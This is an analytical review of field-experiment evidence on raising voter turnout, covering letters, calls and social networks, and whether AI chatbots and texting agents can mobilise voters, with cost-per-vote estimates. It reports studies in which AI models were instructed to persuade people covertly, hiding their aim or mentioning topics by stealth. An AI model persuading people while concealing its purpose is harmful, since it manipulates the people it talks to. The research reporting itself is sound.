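### Social pressure

Letters that threatened people with embarrassment raised turnout more than anything else sent by post. Gerber, Green and Larimer ran the experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary, which had few competitive races. They sent one of four letters to about 80,000 households and sent nothing to about 100,000 others. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* gives the results needed to calculate turnout for each letter.

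| What the letter contained | Rise in turnout (points) | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | – | 29.7% |
| An appeal to civic duty | 1.8 | 31.5% |
| The appeal, and notice that researchers were studying the recipient's voting | 2.5 | 32.2% |
| The appeal, and the household's own voting record | 4.9 | 34.6% |
| The appeal, and the neighbours' voting records | 8.1 | 37.8% |

The last two letters also indicated that recipients would learn after the election who had voted. Because every letter carried the same appeal to duty, the differences in turnout between them come from the added pressure. Showing people their neighbours' voting records raised turnout by 6.3 percentage points more than the appeal alone. Households that received this letter were still more likely to vote in the August 2008 primary, though not in that November's presidential election. Many also rang the number on the letter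 to ask to be taken off the mailing list.

The strongest letter did about as well as a visit, even though nobody spoke to these voters. This is evidence against the idea that only a human voice can move people, and software could certainly write and send such letters. But the letters worked because recipients cared about the opinion of real people. Telling recipients that researchers were watching added only 0.7 points to the effect of the appeal to duty, so being observed by distant strangers seems to matter little. There is no obvious reason why being observed by a chatbot would matter more. A canvasser from the next street may create some pressure just by asking, because the voter could run into them again.

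### How the caller talks

Nickerson (2007), in *Quality Is Job One*, argued that voters respond to the quality of a phone call rather than the caller's sincerity. Earlier experiments had suggested that sincerity mattered, because only volunteer callers raised turnout, not paid ones. Before the 2002 congressional elections, Nickerson compared professional and volunteer phone banks in an experiment with more than 100,000 people, and only the professional calls worked. Tone and timing seemed to matter more than the particular message, and calls had less effect the earlier they were made before the election.

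In *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, Ha and Karlan (2008) report that the successful professional callers used interactive scripts, spoke at an easy pace and left short pauses, while the volunteers' calls were less conversational. They estimate that these professional calls raised turnout by about 5 percentage points among the people reached. The nine earlier studies of commercial phone banks found an average effect of half a point, and their results varied no more than chance would produce.

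Nickerson's comparison has a weakness, because the phone banks differed in more than one way and the scripts varied from place to place. Ha and Karlan therefore had a single commercial phone bank use three scripts in North Carolina and Missouri before the November 2004 election. The standard script had one exchange between caller and voter and raised turnout by 1.0 point per person reached. A longer script with two exchanges raised it by 3.3 points, or 2.3 after adjusting for past voting and other characteristics. A third script, with three exchanges and a request to get the neighbours to vote, raised it by only 1.3 points (1.9 after adjustment), although they had expected it to do best. They concluded that conversation helps if the call keeps to one purpose. An agent that can talk about anything for as long as the voter likes may be less effective than one that sticks to the election.

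Commercial callers have a reason to hurry. Gerber and Green (2017), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, note that clients pay calling firms for the number of people they reach, whatever the effect on turnout, and that a caller can complete about 50 calls an hour. Volunteers are under less pressure, but Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, describes their calls as having had a "less consistent" effect on turnout. Software can hold thousands of unhurried conversations at once on the final weekend, without getting tired or skipping parts of the script. If Nickerson's professional calls worked because of their pace and responsiveness, that is the part of personal contact AI agents are best placed to supply.

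### Friends and households

On Election Day in 2010, Facebook showed more than 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I voted" button. One comparison group saw the same message without the pictures, and another saw no message (Kiderra, 2012, *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout*). Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched users with voting records. According to SciTechDaily, they estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly, roughly one for every thousand people who saw it, and another 280,000 from people who saw that their friends had voted.

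Nearly all of this influence passed between close friends, who probably also meet in person. The average user had about 150 friends on Facebook but was close to only about ten. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) reports that a second experiment in 2012 again pointed to the importance of close friendships. Facebook's message was entirely automated, so software can clearly pass influence from one friend to another. But the message worked by showing people what their real friends had done, and a campaign's chatbot is not a friend of the voters it contacts.

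A campaign could instead use software to prompt people to contact their friends, but the results so far are discouraging. In 2018, Vote.org sent its own subscribers one of four series of texts, two of which asked them to recruit someone else. VoteAmerica's *2018 November election warm sms program evaluation* reports that the texts raised subscribers' turnout by an average of 0.24 percentage points. The two series without the recruiting request raised it by 0.49 and 0.30 points, so the two with it must have averaged less than 0.24. These figures don't include any effect on the friends' turnout.

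Vote Rev Action Fund's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024) measured turnout among the friends as well as the people asked to contact them. Before the 2022 midterms, the group's canvassers stopped people in public places in four states and asked them to pledge to remind up to five friends to vote. The group later texted a reminder of the pledge to a random half of those who made it. Turnout was 0.3 percentage points higher among the friends of people in that half, which could easily be chance, and no higher among the pledgers themselves. The experiment tested whether a text from an organisation gets people to contact their friends, and many may not have done so, so the result doesn't show that a friend's message has no effect.

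People also influence whether others in their household vote. In an experiment David Nickerson published in 2008, canvassers in Denver and Minneapolis spoke to people at their doors before the 2002 primaries, urging half of them to vote and the other half to recycle. Gerber and Green report turnout of 56.3% in the first group and 47.7% in the second. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way. Turnout was also higher among housemates of the people urged to vote, even though the canvassers hadn't spoken to those housemates.

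The effect of a text to one person's phone may not spread in the same way. Lindgren and colleagues could not rule out that the spillover to Swedish housemates was zero. Among housemates who were unlikely to vote, turnout fell by 0.9 points for each person in the home who got the text at lunchtime, but it did not fall when the text came in the evening. Lindgren and colleagues had not expected this, and tentatively suggest that a lunchtime reminder may lead a committed voter to vote early and alone, leaving a less committed partner with nobody to go with on election day.

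### Is it the conversation or the person?

This evidence may mean that people respond to an attentive conversation. Nickerson's successful callers were paid professionals, and they did better than local volunteers. Ha and Karlan's experiment used the same callers and changed only the script. If so, an AI agent that listens, pauses and answers properly should be able to do the same job.

The other reading is that people respond to a person who has made an effort, belongs to the area or could think less of them. Gerber and Green's review has some support for this. In a California farming community in 2001, a team of Latino canvassers raised turnout by 4.7 points among Latinos and 2.5 points among other residents, although they reached slightly more of the others. The choice of message made no difference. The groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, the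 canvassers' identity mattered more than their message.

Canvassing in person does not always raise turnout. When students in Fresno canvassed as part of a university course in 2003, turnout was 14.9% among the people they targeted and 15.2% in the control group. This result is consistent with either explanation of why personal contact works, since the students may have talked badly or may not have cared much. Barack Obama's campaign evidently thought conviction was important. Nickerson reports that, for its persuasion calls in early 2012, the campaign suggested that volunteers read out only the talking points they believed in most firmly. Every volunteer worked from this script, so the experiment on these calls can't show whether conviction helped.

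Experiments on deep canvassing come closer to separating the effect of the conversation from the effect of the person having it. Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgemental conversation in which the canvasser encourages someone to see an issue from another person's point of view, and it can change attitudes for months. In *Deep canvassing using AI* (Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, 2025), an AI held such conversations about immigration with some of 1,111 American adults, while the rest discussed a neutral topic. Prejudice against immigrants fell by 0.13 standard deviations and support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.15. Five weeks later, 30% to 40% of the effect remained, or about 0.05 standard deviations.

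Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tried the method on prejudice against transgender people. Their agent identified the topic a person was discussing and replied with a suitable prewritten message. The estimated effect was positive, but the two groups dropped out at different rates, and the researchers could not rule out zero effect after the most cautious adjustment for this. Together, the experiments suggest that software can reproduce some of the effect of a good conversation with a person. However, they measured attitudes, and becoming more sympathetic to immigrants may not make someone more likely to vote.

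### How people judge outreach by AI

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied whether people accept political contact from a machine. They argue that voters can hold a human campaigner socially accountable for what the campaigner says and can take the contact as a sign of real commitment, but can do neither with a chatbot. In February and March 2026 they surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The description randomly varied whether the participant would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the purpose was to inform or to persuade.

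The table gives the average difference that AI made on seven-point scales, compared with a human campaigner.

| Judgement | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
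| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for willingness to take part. Using AI lowered ratings of acceptability and of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the AI conversations about immigration had. It reduced acceptability about as much as openly trying to persuade people did (−0.50 in the United States and −0.57 in Britain).

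For a campaign that wants to raise turnout, the result on willingness is the most encouraging, since a conversation can only work on people who agree to have one. But the result may reflect how few people wanted to talk to anybody. Average willingness was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, and the campaign always opposed the participant on an issue they cared about, so AI had little room to lower willingness further. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that a campaign could get many replies while losing the trust of the people replying.

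A simple reminder to vote does not appear to escape the AI penalty, even though it isn't trying to change anyone's mind. In Britain, the penalty on several measures was larger for informational outreach than for persuasive outreach. In the United States, it did not differ significantly between the two. A nonpartisan group that people trust may therefore have more to lose from using a chatbot than a party they already distrust.

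None of this shows how AI outreach affects turnout. Participants judged written descriptions that did not concern getting people to vote, and they never dealt with an agent. A supporter who gets a useful answer from their own party about where to vote might feel differently. Participants also knew that the contact described would be with AI. Real voters would know this only if the campaign told them, as some laws require, or if they guessed.

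A company that sells such agents reports a more favourable reaction. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Convos co-founder Andrew Missey says some people ask more questions and have "longer, more meaningful conversations" when they know they are texting with AI. He called this anecdotal and acknowledged that other people are reluctant. This is very weak evidence, because Missey has a product to sell and gave no figures. People who dislike the idea may never reply, so they wouldn't lower the average length of the conversations. Longer conversations also don't necessarily lead people to vote.

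There is slightly better evidence that such people exist. In the British half of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, the more people usually avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to take part with the chatbot relative to the human. Each additional point on the seven-point avoidance scale increased this relative willingness by 0.15 points. The American estimate was 0.10 and could be due to chance.

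## Has a conversation with a machine made people vote?

In trials in 2018 and 2019, reminders from a chatbot got some people to vote. The trials predate today's language models, and the chatbot did little more than tell people where and when to go. Researchers have since measured how language models affect what voters know, whether they intend to vote, and whether they will sign a petition or give money to charity. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that uses official records to check whether a conversation with a language model raises turnout.

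### The Resistbot trials

Resistbot started in 2017 as a chatbot that turned people's text messages into faxes to Congress. Its users had already chosen to deal with a machine about politics, so its messages reached people who knew it. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, analysed a trial among 46,069 of them before Wisconsin's April 2019 election for a state Supreme Court seat. The chatbot reminded one group to vote and gave them information about polling places and opening hours. Turnout in the control group was 22.3%, and the reminder raised it by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.0 to 2.6). Reminding all 46,069 people would have produced about 830 extra votes.

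Resistbot ran earlier trials in 2018, in the November general election and in run-offs. Mann describes that year's effects as smaller but statistically significant. The general election trials covered about 1.54 million users and gave two estimates of the effect, 0.29 and 0.24 percentage points, or two to three extra votes per thousand people.

In that midterm, ordinary text messages raised turnout about as much as reminders from a chatbot that people had signed up to use. Vote.org's texts raised it by 0.24 percentage points among the organisation's own subscribers and by 0.25 points among people who had no link with it.

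The Wisconsin result is better than the 0.58-point average for cold texts in low-salience elections. But Dale and Strauss found that plain texts raised turnout by 3.0 points among people who had given out their numbers, so the users' existing link with Resistbot could explain the difference even if the chatbot had no effect. The kind of election probably mattered too. The users cared enough about politics to write to Congress, yet fewer than a quarter of the control group have a recorded vote that April. Many of the others may not have known about the judicial election, and may have needed little convincing once they did, whereas hardly anyone who wrote to Congress can have been unaware of the 2018 midterms.

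Mann expects a chatbot to work because people often experience an exchange with one as similar to an exchange with a person. If so, a chatbot might be more effective than other impersonal contact and just as cheap. The trials can't test this idea, because they compared a reminder from the chatbot with no reminder. To find out what the chatbot added, Resistbot would have had to send a third group the same words as an ordinary text. The reminder also didn't require a conversation, since a user could just read the polling hours.

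Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann less than $2,500 for his time, but it had no right to review the paper, and his contract let him publish whatever he found. The increase in turnout itself is therefore fairly believable. It shows that people who sign up for a piece of software will accept its prompt to vote, and that a few of them will act on it.

### AI voter guides

A chatbot might also raise turnout by making an election easier to understand. In November 2024, Californians faced ten statewide ballot measures, and the official voter guide was 144 pages long. Some people may stay home because they don't want to read it but also don't want to vote uninformed.

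Three teams have tested guides that answer questions instead. Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) built a chatbot on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, that drew its answers from California's official guide. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* tested a guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on elections. Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and her colleagues made one for young people with no party, according to a university article (Macdonald, 2026). None of the teams looked up who voted.

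| Source | Participants | Outcome closest to turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | 1,463 California voters | Whether people said they had voted | No clear effect |
| Stanford University | 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas | Whether people said they intended to vote | Higher intention |
| Macdonald, on Sevi's chatbot | Nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 | "Voting intention" | Little effect |

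BallotBot did help people find information. Ash and colleagues gave half their participants the chatbot and the other half the official guide on screen, then quizzed each person on one of three ballot measures, which covered the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, the guide group got 76% right and the BallotBot group scored 14 percentage points higher. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to those questions. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a similar quiz taken without any help.

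After the election, 85% of the guide group said they had voted on their assigned measure and 93% said they had voted for president. The estimates for BallotBot users were 0.7 and 2.3 points lower, with margins of error of roughly 4.5 and 3.5 points. These results provide little evidence about mobilisation. Most campaign contact raises turnout by a fraction of a point, which is too little to detect among the 901 people in this comparison, and few people are left to mobilise in a group where 93% report voting. By then 38% of the original participants had dropped out. They were about four years younger on average than those who stayed, so the survey probably lost many of the people who most needed encouragement to vote. And since the control group had the same official information, the experiment compared two ways of presenting a guide and couldn't measure the effect of either compared with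 no guide.

Ash and colleagues also recorded whether people kept using the guides after the paid survey, which matters more for mobilisation. During the survey, when each correct quiz answer earned 20 cents, everyone assigned to BallotBot used it, and about a third of their messages were pasted quiz questions. Afterwards, the researchers sent people a reminder with a link to keep using their guide for free. Only about 14% opened either source in the following week, and BallotBot did no better than the ordinary guide. BallotBot did better at the end of the first survey, when 12% of its users clicked through to information about another measure, compared with 7% of those with the ordinary guide.

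The Stanford experiment had the most encouraging result. People who used the AI guide reported a higher intention to vote than a control group that used whatever source of election information they preferred, so the difference can't come merely from spending a few minutes on the election. Those who used the guide also rated it as accurate and unbiased, and reported less hostility towards the other party. But a stated intention to vote is a weak sign of turnout, particularly just after a helpful conversation.

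Sevi's chatbot tests more directly whether a lack of knowledge keeps people away from politics. It asked young people which issues mattered to them and explained where the parties stood, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Their knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others, but this had little effect on party preference or voting intention. "Voting intention" may mean which party they would choose rather than whether they would vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the paper, reports weaker effects on vote preferences and party evaluations. Sevi suspects polarisation put these voters off, since they could now tell the parties apart and still not want to join either.

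Two German studies address the question without a randomised comparison of turnout. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) used surveys, chat logs and interviews to study 331 people who used a voting-advice chatbot before the 2024 European election. In *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?*, Hoffmann draws on a January 2026 survey of 1,200 Germans and argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT can raise turnout by giving people free, quick answers about parties and voting procedures. Studies like these can show who the users are and what they value, but they can't easily show that a chatbot got people to vote, because someone who asks ChatGPT about party programmes is probably more interested in the election than someone who doesn't.

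Even an excellent guide can mobilise only the people who open it. Stanford University notes that people with little political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides, and that 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), the article on the Stanford experiment, also reports a national survey in which a significant share of American adults were open to the idea of an AI voter guide, so the audience may grow over time. But none of the guide experiments tested contacting people who hadn't asked for anything, as get-out-the-vote campaigns do.

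### Getting people to sign a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a conversation with a language model can make people do something political. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conducted in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant was paired with a real petition, such as one for proportional representation or one against facial recognition. Most then had a text conversation with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

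Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who did went to a separate page, where they had to enter their name and e-mail address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The experiments used different persuasion strategies and partly different petitions and models, so the larger effect in the second doesn't show that AI had become better at getting people to sign in six months.

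In the first experiment, talking to the AI about the petition also led people to give eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep a separate donation with it when they could switch to another charity. The effect on effort was weaker. Participants could raise extra money by clicking the screen up to 100 times, and the AI conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition about child poverty was excluded.

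Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of getting people to act in the second experiment. One was to help participants make a concrete plan, much as the phone callers in Pennsylvania did. Others were to ask for a series of small promises, stir participants' emotions, or have them imagine regretting not signing. All eight increased signatures, but letting the model choose from all the techniques worked best, with a gain of 23.7 points. Planning came next at 21.2 and the series of promises third at 20.6, while facts about the issue came last at 16.2. With about a thousand people per strategy, the small differences near the top may be due to chance.

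Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their attitudes to the petition. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signatures rose by about the same amount either way. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not find a correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

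Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation for attitudes to explain. The comparison of instructions is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

The most important finding for mobilisation is that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but increased signatures mostly among people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuasion and mobilisation. A party's turnout campaign contacts people who probably support it already and only needs them to vote. If the pattern carries over to voting, a campaign can't use tests of how well an AI agent changes minds to judge how well it will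 mobilise supporters. The finding that almost nobody changes sides late in a general election would also be no reason to expect the agent to fail at mobilising them.

Part of this pattern may arise because most of the people who might be persuaded to sign were sympathetic from the start. Someone who opposes a petition is unlikely to sign it after a seven-minute chat, even if their opposition softens. Any decent appeal, including a leaflet, might produce the same pattern. The experiment didn't include a leaflet, and its control group talked about something else, so it can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of hearing any case for the petition.

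Voting is also much harder than signing a petition. Participants could sign within a minute of the conversation, without leaving their chairs, while the AI's arguments were still fresh. A voter usually has to remember days later, make time, and perhaps travel and queue. Some supporters stay home because they lack motivation, which a good conversation may provide. Others have a sick child or a double shift, or missed the registration deadline. The petition experiments did not involve those obstacles, although an agent might help with a few of them, for example by finding early voting hours.

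The researchers had also paid people for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck for this kind of AI influence may be getting people to engage, rather than finding the right technique. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters to join their paid chatbot study, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. A campaign should expect a better response, because joining the study meant months of regular use, a far bigger commitment than answering a text. In the study's stealth group, the chatbot looked for natural chances to mention basic income, but after five weeks it had found one with only a third of participants. To reach most of its users, a general-purpose assistant would probably have to bring up an election itself rather than wait for politics to come up.

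### AI against professional fundraisers

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published a direct comparison between AI and professional canvassers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children from about 22,600 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants in a paid survey had a text conversation with one of the canvassers, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

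The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers (interval 2.6 to 9.5). Voting is more like deciding whether to give than deciding how much, because each voter has only one ballot. The six-point lead is therefore more relevant to turnout, and it is much less dramatic than the threefold difference in the effect on average donations.

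The format also favored the AI. The canvassers had to type and couldn't paste in prepared answers, so the result doesn't show that software would do better than a canvasser at someone's door. In the same paper's experiments on attitudes, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while champion debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. They didn't repeat this test with donations. An agent that texts voters would also have to keep its messages short, or few people would read them, but it could still reply faster than a volunteer.

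The donation result is also difficult to apply to voting. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, with concrete facts about the charity's work. A fundraiser can honestly say what a pound will buy, but a campaigner can rarely say what one vote will change, since even a close election is almost never decided by a single ballot. An agent could talk about what voters achieve together, about duty, or about a local race that a few hundred votes would decide, but it would have less to say about the effect of one person's action than the AI did when raising money for Save the Children.

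In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again and gave them another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second donation. This suggests that one conversation won't turn somebody into a regular donor or, by analogy, a regular voter. The lack of an effect after so long matters less to a campaign, which can contact people in the final week, but nobody measured how much of the effect remained after three or ten days.

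### The missing turnout trial

No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned voters to a conversation with a language model and then used voting records to check who voted. Some campaigns already use AI agents, but without a control group their accounts can't show whether the agents raised turnout. Results from the November 2026 midterms may still appear, since states can take weeks or months to update their records of who voted. The Stanford team is planning a trial of VoteMate, a nonpartisan AI assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot. The stated aim is to test whether the assistant gives people the knowledge to make informed decisions and how it compares with other tools. The published plan doesn't mention turnout.

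One reason for the gap may be the size of experiment needed. An AI agent that contacts voters by text would begin with a message, and the Resistbot trials suggest that this message would have roughly the same effect as any other reminder. The conversation could add votes only among those who reply. Suppose it added 0.2 percentage points across the whole list, on top of the reminder. With turnout near 50%, an experiment would need about 1.9 million people across two groups to have a good chance of detecting that effect. Even Resistbot's 1.54 million users in 2018 would have been too few. The petition experiments detected effects of 13 and 20 points with fewer than 10,000 participants each.

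## How many votes could automated outreach add, and at what cost?

Nobody has measured how many votes an AI agent adds, but a rough estimate needs only three figures: how many people the campaign contacts, how many of them talk to the agent, and how much a message or conversation raises the chance that someone votes. Campaigns and their suppliers have published some numbers for the first two. The best substitutes for the third are the average effects found in field experiments on text messages and volunteer calls.

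### How a campaign runs an AI agent

The campaign chooses whom to text and gives the supplier the material its agent may use. Campaigns & Elections reports that clients of Convos, an AI texting start-up, provide candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases. Convos advises its clients to start with a sentence, an introduction and a question.

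If the recipient replies, the agent takes over. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, says the agent responds within 30 seconds and in any language. It stops texting people who opt out. Voters can text the number again at any point in the campaign. Deseret News reports that Convos also tells campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often in these conversations.

Carroll has also said that Convos differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it relies only on material from the client. This probably means that the facts in its answers come from that material. Software that can respond to any question in any language almost certainly uses a large language model to write its answers, and Watson (2026), in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reports that campaign texting agents run on such models. Restricting an agent to the client's material makes it easier to keep on message,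 but the model can still misread a question or get a fact wrong.

### From "Ashley" to the 2026 midterms

In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley. Within weeks it had made thousands of calls to likely primary voters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use...* (2023). *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work* (Sifry, 2024) reports that Ashley's maker, the London start-up Civox, planned to reach tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of that year and six figures soon afterwards. Daniels's spokesman said in an iNFOnews report that some people had thorough conversations with Ashley, while many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone system. He didn't think the calls could replace live conversations.

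The boom in AI calls that Civox predicted for 2024 does not seem to have happened. Federal regulators restricted calls with AI-generated voices that year, after someone used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. In April 2026, a Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* still described AI agents that phone voters as something for the future.

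Text agents have spread faster. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026, and aimed to reach more than 100 by the end of the year. Vector Political, another supplier, had sent 2.5 million texts by July. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used a text agent in the November midterms. Parsi told Watson he was "personally pretty against AI" and has proposed blocking new data centres that local people don't support. He said using AI to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

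Republican political consultants report using AI more than Democratic ones do. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Axios, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used it daily at work. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, draws on the same association's data and puts the Republican lead at about 20 percentage points. But these figures cover every use of AI, including making adverts and analysing data. The campaigns publicly known to have used AI agents to talk to voters were mostly Democratic or allied with Democrats, including those of Daniels and Parsi. Suppliers told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, so some Republican examples may be unreported. NPR also had difficulty establishing how many campaigns in either party were using AI to text voters.

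### How many people reply?

The case for these agents is that they remove a bottleneck in handling replies. Missey (2026), in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach*, argues that the hard part of messaging 100,000 people is handling the 20,000 replies, not sending the messages. Missey, the other co-founder of Convos, offers those numbers only as an example, and his own company got far fewer replies in Wisconsin.

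That campaign took place before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group that wanted the liberal candidate Chris Taylor to win, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is a response rate of about 0.9%. Deseret News also reports more than 10,000 but calls them conversations. If the count includes people who only replied "stop", there were fewer real conversations.

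Vector Political reports a much higher rate. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. The statements are compatible if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. A response rate of 5% to 10% would mean 125,000 to 250,000 replies, and 10% to 20% of those would be 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges. The 2.5 million may also include several texts to the same person.

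This is consistent with an older experiment from 2016, in which researchers texted young voters to ask about their voting plans and 5.8% answered in some way. So it seems reasonable to assume that several people in a hundred will reply to a political text and about one in a hundred will have a proper conversation.

The Wisconsin agent had about 500 conversations a day for less than three weeks. If each had taken a volunteer ten minutes, the campaign would have needed about 80 hours of volunteer work a day. A large organisation could manage that without an agent, although its volunteers would reply more slowly and would struggle with some languages. The agent would be more useful to a small campaign with few volunteers.

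### How many votes might the Wisconsin texts have produced?

Averages from earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of how many votes a campaign of this size could add. A cold text raises turnout by 0.58 percentage points per person targeted in a low-salience election and by 0.22 points in a high-salience one. A volunteer's phone call raises it by 3.62 and 2.28 points, respectively, per person reached. The table applies the text effects to 1.1 million texts and the call effects to 10,000 conversations, assuming that talking to the agent works as well as talking to a volunteer.

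Neither report on the Wisconsin campaign gives its cost, so the last row assumes seven cents for each person texted, or $77,000 in total.

| | Low-salience estimates | High-salience estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes from the texts | 6,380 | 2,420 |
| Extra votes from the conversations | 362 | 228 |
| Total | 6,742 | 2,648 |
| Cost per extra vote | $11 | $29 |

The texts account for more than 90% of the votes in both columns, and they would have produced those votes even if nobody had answered the replies. Without the conversations, the cost per vote rises only to $12 in the first column and $32 in the second. Doubling the conversations would add 362 votes in the first column and 228 in the second.

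These numbers are an illustration, because nobody has published an estimate of what the Wisconsin texts did to turnout. Even the average effect of cold texts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that implies about 4,100 to 8,700 votes in a low-salience election and 550 to 4,300 in a high-salience one. The price per person is a guess, and each additional cent adds about $1.60 to the cost of a vote in the low-salience election and more than $4 in the high-salience one.

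Defend Our Courts was also trying to persuade people. It chose undecided voters, and its opening text invited them to ask about Taylor's record "any time before you head to the polls on Tuesday". That wording also reminded them when the election was, so the text may have had some of the effect of an ordinary reminder.

Some of the extra votes would also have gone to Taylor's opponent. If the 6,742 extra voters had split 60 to 40 in Taylor's favour, her margin would have grown by about 1,350 votes, at $57 each. With a list of people who supported her nine to one, the same number of extra voters would have added almost 5,400 votes to her margin, at about $14 each. In this example, choosing a better list helps the candidate far more than improving the conversations.

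It is also unclear which column suits this election. It was low-salience by Mann and Haenschen's definition, but Wisconsin's court races are no longer ordinary judicial races. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* describes that year's contest as drawing national attention and more than $50 million in campaign spending. Many others were also contacting voters in 2026. America Votes, which coordinates progressive groups, says its Wisconsin coalition knocked on more than 90,000 doors and made over 220,000 phone calls, while its partners sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. Taylor won by 20 points, so she would have won under either column's estimate.

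If volunteers reached 10% to 12% of the people they called, the coalition's 220,000 calls would have produced 22,000 to 26,000 conversations. The AI agent had fewer than half as many, although its sponsors texted 1.1 million people.

### When would the conversations matter more?

Far more people would have to take part in text conversations for these to add as many votes as the texts themselves. Using the averages above, 16% of recipients would need to have a conversation in a low-salience election (0.58 divided by 3.62), and just under 10% in a high-salience one. Missey's example of 20,000 replies per 100,000 texts would pass both thresholds if every reply turned into a conversation. The top of Vector Political's range would just reach the high-salience threshold. People actually seem to have conversations at about a tenth of the rate needed.

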